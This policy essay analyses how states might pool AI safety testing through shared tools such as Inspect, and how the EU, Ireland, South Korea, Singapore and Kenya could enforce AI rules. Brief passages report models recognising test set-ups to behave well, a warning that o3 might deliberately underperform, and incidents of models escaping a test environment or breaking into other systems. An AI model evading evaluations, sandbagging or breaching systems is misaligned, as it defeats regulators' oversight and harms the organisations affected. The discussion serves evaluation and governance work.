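A copy of Inspect that nobody maintains soon becomes outdated. Inspect had 128 versions in its first 17 months, about one every four days. In November 2026, Generality Labs released a version of Inspect Evals that requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later. A state that had frozen its copy of Inspect at version 0.3.224, from May, would have had to update it to use the new release.

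Other countries would therefore need engineers as well as the code. If three engineers at $150,000 a year each could maintain Inspect, the nine remaining members of the Network could pay for them with $50,000 each. A small state would struggle to pay the full $450,000 alone. AI companies could afford it more easily, and Husain reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use Inspect. But if they paid, regulators would depend on the companies they regulate to maintain their testing tools.

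Anthropic tried to avoid this kind of conflict by giving Petri, its open-source tool for testing how models behave, to Meridian Labs. It wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral. The move puts Petri's development outside any AI company, but Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement who will pay for it.

### A single fault can reach every user

The clearest documented case of a shared fault is the Hugging Face update that stopped some evaluations in Inspect Evals from working. Users at least knew something was wrong, and the maintainers could fix the code once for everyone. Arcadia warned that a changed dependency (outside software that an evaluation relies on) can also alter an evaluation's behavior without anyone noticing. Every institute using that evaluation would then get a plausible but wrong score.

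Sharing a test makes institutes' errors happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose ten institutes each use their own test, and each test has an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability. There is about a 40% chance that at least one institute misses it, but the others will probably notice the disagreement. If all ten instead share one test with the same 5% chance of missing it, there is a 5% chance that they all miss the ability and nobody disagrees.

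A shared test also gives developers a single target. They can train a model until it passes without making it safer in situations the test leaves out. Anthropic has used one shared test, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the British institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic can use Petri to find and fix problems in a model before release, but the British institute is then more likely to find new problems with a test that Anthropic hasn't run.

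Models may also learn to recognise a common set-up. Anthropic reports that a model can often tell from artificial details that it is being tested. It has released an add-on that runs Petri with the instructions and software of a real product. If every institute used Inspect's standard agent with similar prompts, a model that learned to recognise them could behave well in all of the institutes' tests.

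### Monoculture and lock-in

Shared mistakes of this kind are the danger of what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". She also warns of lock-in, where an institute that has shared a strategy or research agenda with several others may find it harder to correct course. Software creates a similar problem, because each evaluation an institute writes for Inspect adds to the work of moving to another framework, even if Inspect turns out to be a poor fit.

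Her framework for deciding what to share leaves out both risks, so Inspect counts as an easy case, even though a tool that is safe to share is also the kind everyone is most likely to end up using.

More people can inspect a shared tool if its code is open rather than secret, and anyone who dislikes its direction can continue from a copy. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) presented Inspect as a way to foster collaboration on safety testing, especially in the public sector. By late summer 2025, 192 accounts had reported problems or requested features, and the maintainers took nine days on average to close a report. A software engineer at the British institute said that reports from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in guiding work on Inspect itself.

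Open code addresses the worry about lock-in better than the worry about monoculture. A dissatisfied institute can take the code and develop it separately, though that takes work. But people report the faults they notice, such as crashes, and they may never notice a score that is wrong by a few points. Opening the code also doesn't stop developers from training on a public test.

### The American center changes course

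States that rely on shared tools are also exposed to political change in the countries that provide them. The American institute still had "safety" in its name when it hosted the Network's first meeting in November 2024. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the renamed center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. In February 2026, NIST said that the center's work in the Network should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the center would continue to advocate for American interests.

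All members presumably consider their national interests, but the center's duty to guard American companies against foreign regulation makes it an uncertain partner for a small state that wants to regulate those companies.

The center's position became less stable in 2026, when it was renamed CAISSI. An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on 8 November reported that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center's budget is still $10 million a year.

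The center has also moved closer to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent.

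Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the center could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models before release, and Reuters says the center plays a role in pre-release testing. The center may therefore learn more about new models while telling other countries less.

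By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. NIST still publishes guidance, including the draft on uplift studies that came out in late November, and other countries can still use the center's published code, but they no longer get new scores. A regulator that relies on the center's CTF-Archive results for comparison will soon be comparing new models with old ones. It also can't tell whether the center found nothing alarming in a new American model, found something and didn't disclose it, or never tested the model.

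Depending on Britain alone would carry a similar risk. Britain's AI Security Institute announced closer cooperation with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These partnerships could make the shared tools more secure if the partners contributed engineers or money.

### How much duplication to keep

Too much duplication burdens companies as well as governments. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warns that companies could face overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. But institutes can check one another's work without making new demands on companies, for instance by rescoring existing logs.

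A second test is most valuable when it can fail for different reasons from the first. If each of two tests has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, both will miss it 0.25% of the time. If half of each test's risk comes from something they share, such as an answer key, the chance that both miss it is about 2.6%. The second test then removes only about half of the risk, though it costs the same.

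That favours sharing the parts whose faults are easy to notice and duplicating those whose faults are not.

| Part | How a shared fault would appear | Duplicate worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to model providers | Calls fail, usually at once | None |
| Scoring code and answer keys | Scores are plausible but wrong | A second scorer, used on a sample of logs |
| Standard agent and prompts | The model looks less able, or recognises the test | A different agent on some of the tasks |
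| Task suites | Developers tune their models to the test | Small private suites in several countries |

The second scorer is the cheapest of these. The faults behind Singapore's low mathematics score in the 2024 pilot affected about 6% of the problems, so a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of including at least one affected problem. At 20 minutes per transcript and $60 an hour, a careful reader could check the sample for $1,000. But this check wouldn't reveal that a better prompt would have improved the model's performance. Finding that out requires another run.

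Writing a second version of a test also takes less work than it used to. Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use AI coding agents, although a person must review and test the code before submitting it. But if two institutes use the same coding model, it may make the same mistake in both versions.

The institutes don't all need to repeat part of every test. In the earlier example, a small state would spend $800,000 a year running tests by itself. If ten countries shared the runs but each repeated a tenth of every test, each would pay $152,000. If only one partner repeated that tenth for the group, with the members taking turns, each would pay $88,000. For each test, the other eight would have to trust two institutes instead of checking for themselves, so the partner should have its own tools and no stake in the first institute's result.

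## Whether pooled testing lets smaller states enforce rules

Suppose two institutes with separate tools both find that a new model gives usable help with cyberattacks, and they send their results to a small state that bans such models. To act on the results, the state needs a law that the developer has broken, access to the model, a threshold for how much help is prohibited, evidence that holds up when the developer disputes it, and a penalty serious enough to matter to the developer.

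### From a score to a sanction

Only a legislature can create the legal duty that a state would enforce. Shared tests can show lawmakers which abilities can be measured, but a state with good tests and no law can only publish a bad result and ask the company to respond. Which tests are useful also depends on how the duty is worded. A duty on companies that put models on the market may not cover a model still in the laboratory, while a duty on hospitals or banks that use AI covers organisations the state already supervises.

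Shared tools don't give a regulator access to unreleased or restricted models. For those it needs the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access, and that power is weak if the company has no office, representative or significant sales in the country. The regulator can use results from an institute that has access instead of running its own test, if the developer and both governments allow the exchange.

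Laws set thresholds that determine when a measurement has legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and South Korea's law uses 10²⁶ for its safety duties. A regulator can apply such a rule without testing the model, so pooled testing doesn't help. However, the amount of computing used in training is a crude guide to what a model can do.

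Suppose a state instead banned models that solve more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks, and a model solved 54 of 100. The developer could reasonably object, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would do at least that well about one time in four. That model would score 54% or higher about one time in ten on 285 tasks, and less than 3% of the time on 600. A shared task suite helps because few small states could write 600 tasks.

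The developer will also look for faults in the test, and the institutes' joint exercises suggest that it may find some. Shared software helps because it records the settings and transcripts in a form that the developer's experts can check. The regulator can defend a shared result only if the institute that produced it names the model, hands over its logs and answers questions about them.

Whether the developer minds the penalty depends on the size of the fine and the market. Let π be the company's yearly profit in the country, K the yearly cost of obeying the rule, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator detects a violation, proves it and collects the money. A company that cares only about money earns π − K if it obeys, π − pF if it ignores the rule, and nothing if it leaves. It obeys only if

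K < pF and K < π.

Pooled testing raises p, and mutual acceptance lowers K because the company has to deal with fewer institutes. Neither changes F or π. If obeying costs $1 million and the maximum fine is $20,000, the company saves money by ignoring the rule even if the regulator catches it every time. If the fine is $600 million, a 1% chance of paying it is enough to make the company obey.

A state can also threaten a ban, but a ban costs the company only the profit it makes there. A company that makes $500,000 a year in the country would leave rather than spend $1 million to comply, though it may comply anyway if it cares about its reputation. If ten such states adopt the same rule, the company stands to lose $5 million a year, and it may have to make the change only once. Small states can therefore gain more from sharing a rule than from sharing tests.

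### The EU as a single enforcer

The 27 members of the European Union share one AI law, the *EU AI Act*. They also share an enforcer for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. Article 88 gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models, and the Commission entrusts the work to its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including evaluating the models and assessing the risks.

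These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI are also in force in December 2026, as are most of its duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which apply from 2 December. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August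 2028. One reason was that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, but its request must give the developer the reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

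The British institute has to ask developers for access, while the European Commission can order them to provide it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an order to cover a model's weights, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can access. The developer may also have to switch off logging so that it can't follow what the testers do. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

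Such deep access matters because testers can miss a great deal through an ordinary connection. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's test of OpenAI's o3, which METR warned would be unreliable if the model deliberately underperformed. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, also asked for an explicit right to test versions without safeguards. The final article on access doesn't mention such versions, though employee-level access could include them.

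A developer that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions, but may not share them with the developer. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases, and some confidential and internal papers of public authorities are exempt from disclosure. These rights are fair to the developer but could discourage institutes from sharing secret tests. If an institute lends the AI Office a private task suite and the results become evidence, the developer's outside lawyers and experts may get to read the questions.

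The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026, relaying a Euronews report). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described further questions to both companies and an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter also called for the EU to develop the ability to verify what developers report about their own models, since the most demanding duties depend on those reports.

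The Act may not cover some of these incidents, and better tests would not change that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are also questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

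The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the office's new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about 1.3 people for each of the 27 member countries, so a small member gets the use of a much larger team than its share would pay for. But the team is small for the companies it has to supervise, and money alone won't enlarge it quickly. Transformer reported in 2025 that the office could hire only EU citizens, was under pressure to balance nationalities, and hired so slowly that candidates accepted other jobs. At least two of its staff had left for the British institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

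The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant when Transformer wrote. It can also use outside experts, but Uuk thinks qualified evaluators are so scarce that the EU should let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028. That would bring in people who know how the models work, but it would make the evaluators somewhat less independent. The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office adequate staff, but it leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

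### What this leaves to Ireland

Ireland doesn't need its own team to test general-purpose models, because the EU's AI Office can evaluate them. Ireland keeps some influence over this work, since the Office must consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, before evaluating a model.

The arrangement differs from the EU's data protection law, under which the authority in the country where a company has its European base usually takes the lead. Many American technology companies have that base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission has handled some of the largest cases, and in 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. Ireland's market alone could not have supported such a fine, but the Commission was enforcing a European law that bases the maximum fine on a company's worldwide turnover. The case concerned transfers of personal data to the United States, so the Commission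 didn't have to test a model.

Ireland still has to police most other AI systems under the Act. It has divided this work among 15 authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Many other member states have been slower. Marcelin noted that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

Suppose an Irish company sells recruitment software built on another company's model. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Irish authority can request documents, evaluate the software and fine the company. If the authority cannot finish its evaluation because it lacks information about the underlying model, the European Commission's *Article 75* requires the AI Office to supply, within 30 days, any information the Office considers relevant.

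If the same company makes the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is usually responsible for the case. Ireland can ask the office to act but may wait four months to hear whether it will, and several models could come out in that time. Ireland also has to help with inspections on its territory, which could take up a lot of staff time because so many technology companies have offices there.

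Public tests of hacking or mathematics are of little use for assessing the recruitment software. The authority needs to know how the software treats real applicants, which depends on the employer's instructions and data as well as the model. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete systems of this kind. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it recommends identifying the risks of the particular use, building a realistic test environment and representative data, and combining automated marking with human judgement. Ireland can use this method, but someone still has to write Irish job applications for the tests.

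The EU plans to share testing facilities for such work too. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would test products for national authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. They are meant to strengthen member states' capacities, according to the Act's explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*. For Ireland, such a facility could be more useful than free software because it would come with people who can run it. But the article sets no deadline for creating one and doesn't guarantee any country a share of its time.

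### South Korea, Singapore and Kenya

States outside such a union must supply their own law, market and enforcement staff. These three members of the Network have very different powers.

| State | What it may require | What it may test | What it may punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Risk assessments and risk management for the largest models; labels on AI-generated content; a local representative for large foreign companies | Models its institute can obtain; the ministry can demand documents and inspect companies it suspects of violations | Failure to tell users about AI, appoint a representative or obey an order: up to 30 million won |
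| Singapore | Compliance with data protection, election and sector laws; its general AI frameworks are voluntary | Models that are public or that developers provide voluntarily | Violations of existing laws; for data protection, up to S$1 million or 10% of local turnover, whichever is higher |
| Kenya | Compliance with data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions | Public models, and systems used by organisations it supervises | Data protection violations: up to 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |

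South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the law closest to the EU's. The country also has an AI safety institute, skilled engineers and its own AI developers. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer could easily pay that amount. The government can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is the same. Better testing would help the government prove more violations, but it would not raise the fine for each one.

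Singapore is better equipped to test AI models than to enforce rules on them. It ran the multilingual tests in two joint exercises and wrote the open-source testing tool Moonshot, so it can produce evidence that most countries would have to get from others. But it has preferred voluntary frameworks to a general AI law, partly to remain attractive to companies. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, Singapore can warn the public, advise its ministries not to buy the model, or use a sector-specific law if one applies. It could more easily require testing of a bank's chatbot than of the American model behind it.

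Kenya's maximum fine is about $39,000, and it is lower for companies with a small turnover. Even so, in 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a foreign project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the data it had collected from Kenyans. Kenya could stop Worldcoin's work because the project needed people and scanning devices in the country, which a company that provides a model over the internet may not have.

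Kenya could get further by setting terms for the AI systems it buys. A government can require access and tests in the contract, and refuse to pay if the system fails. This requires no AI law, and shared tools help the government carry out the tests. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026), which describes a meeting Kenya co-hosted in Geneva, reports that officials wanted to know how to judge the specific systems they were buying. It recommends testing whether a service helps the people it is for, and tracking measures such as how often staff overrule the system. It also warns that an independent evaluator who repeats the seller's claims is worse than none, because officials will trust the result more than they should.

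Buying power has limits, though. A government can't use a contract to control what criminals do with a model, and the seller may depend on a foreign model that it can't inspect. IDinsight similarly points out that a state can keep all its citizens' records within its borders and still rely on a model it can't examine.

### Whether cost is the main barrier

Much of the AI that states want to regulate is in use on their own territory. If a Kenyan hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first, the state can already inspect the hospital and order it to stop, and may lack only the means to test the system. The main barrier is then cost, which pooling can reduce. In the earlier example, free software and public tasks cut a small state's yearly bill from $5 million to $3.7 million, which could determine whether it tests at all. Any state can also easily obtain open-weight models and gather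 evidence about them with cheap tests, although a ban is hard to enforce once people have copies.

Weak rules, rather than the cost of testing, limit enforcement in Singapore and South Korea. Singapore can already test, but its frameworks aren't binding, and a larger testing budget wouldn't change that. South Korea's fines are low and would stay low even if every test were free.

The EU's experience suggests that even a large bloc can have trouble getting access to models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners. Brussels had been negotiating for it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But the agency is separate from the AI Office, whose powers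 were then less than six weeks old, so the delay doesn't show that a formal order would fail.

A developer's home government can also hinder enforcement. In June, Anthropic halted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported. A day later, Euronews reported a warning from the European Commission in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). If the United States forbids a company to supply a model abroad and Europe fines the company, it faces conflicting laws, and a small state has even less influence over the outcome.

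The staff shortage is partly about money, since higher pay would attract more evaluators. Pooling also keeps 27 countries from bidding against each other for the same few people. But the EU's nationality rule and slow hiring would remain even with a larger budget, and free software such as Inspect saves more time for engineers than for the experts who judge whether a result is dangerous.

Cheaper testing can make it possible for a small state to enforce rules on AI used by local organisations. To enforce them on a commercial model run from abroad, the state first needs leverage over the developer. Ireland has that leverage because it shares a law and a market with the 26 other EU countries. Kenya wouldn't gain the same leverage from an agreement to share only tools or results.

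### Matching the test to the decision

A regulator can also save money by running fewer and smaller tests. In *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which the AI Security Institute summarises, the French institute asks evaluators to know what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. If no result would change anything, the test wastes staff time even if the software and computing are free.

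The advice suits Ireland's position. To refer a case to the AI Office, the Irish authority needs well-founded reasons to suspect a violation, but it doesn't have to prove one. It could run a small test with Inspect, attach the transcripts to its request and leave the deeper investigation to the AI Office, which can demand the access that Ireland lacks. Spending $100,000 to find the model's exact success rate first might only delay the referral.

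Starting with light tests, as the French institute advises, can also save a lot of money. Suppose a state that spends $100,000 on each of eight models first screens all of them for $5,000 each and fully tests only the two that look worrying. Its running costs fall from $800,000 to $240,000. The state saves $560,000 without any agreement with another country, compared with $720,000 if ten countries shared all their runs. The risk is that a quick test with poor prompts misses a dangerous model. The state can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for running the full test, such as the model solving a single hard challenge, and by stating in its report that passing the quick test is only weak evidence of safety.

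The EU also has a legal reason to avoid excessive testing. Its law requires public bodies to act proportionately, so a developer could challenge a test that demands more than its purpose justifies. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains how Mougan, Morlock and colleagues apply this principle to AI evaluations. The researchers work at the AI Office and the Commission's research centre but wrote in a personal capacity. They ask whether a test provides enough information about a specific risk (suitability), whether a less burdensome test would provide about as much (necessity), and whether the information justifies the burden (balancing).

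Suppose the AI Office could learn about a model's hacking ability either by running 600 tasks through an ordinary connection or by doing a study that requires the model's weights. If both would be equally informative, the necessity criterion rules out the study. But if the study would also reveal whether the model was hiding its ability, the office has to weigh that extra information against the burden on the developer and the risk of a leak.

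Mougan and colleagues were concerned with tests under EU law, but a regulator in Nairobi could also spend its budget well by comparing how informative each test is with how much time, computing and access it takes. The researchers want the people who develop evaluations to document both so that regulators can make this comparison. So far, evaluation developers often leave out what a test takes to run, as Ghaderi found for agent benchmarks.
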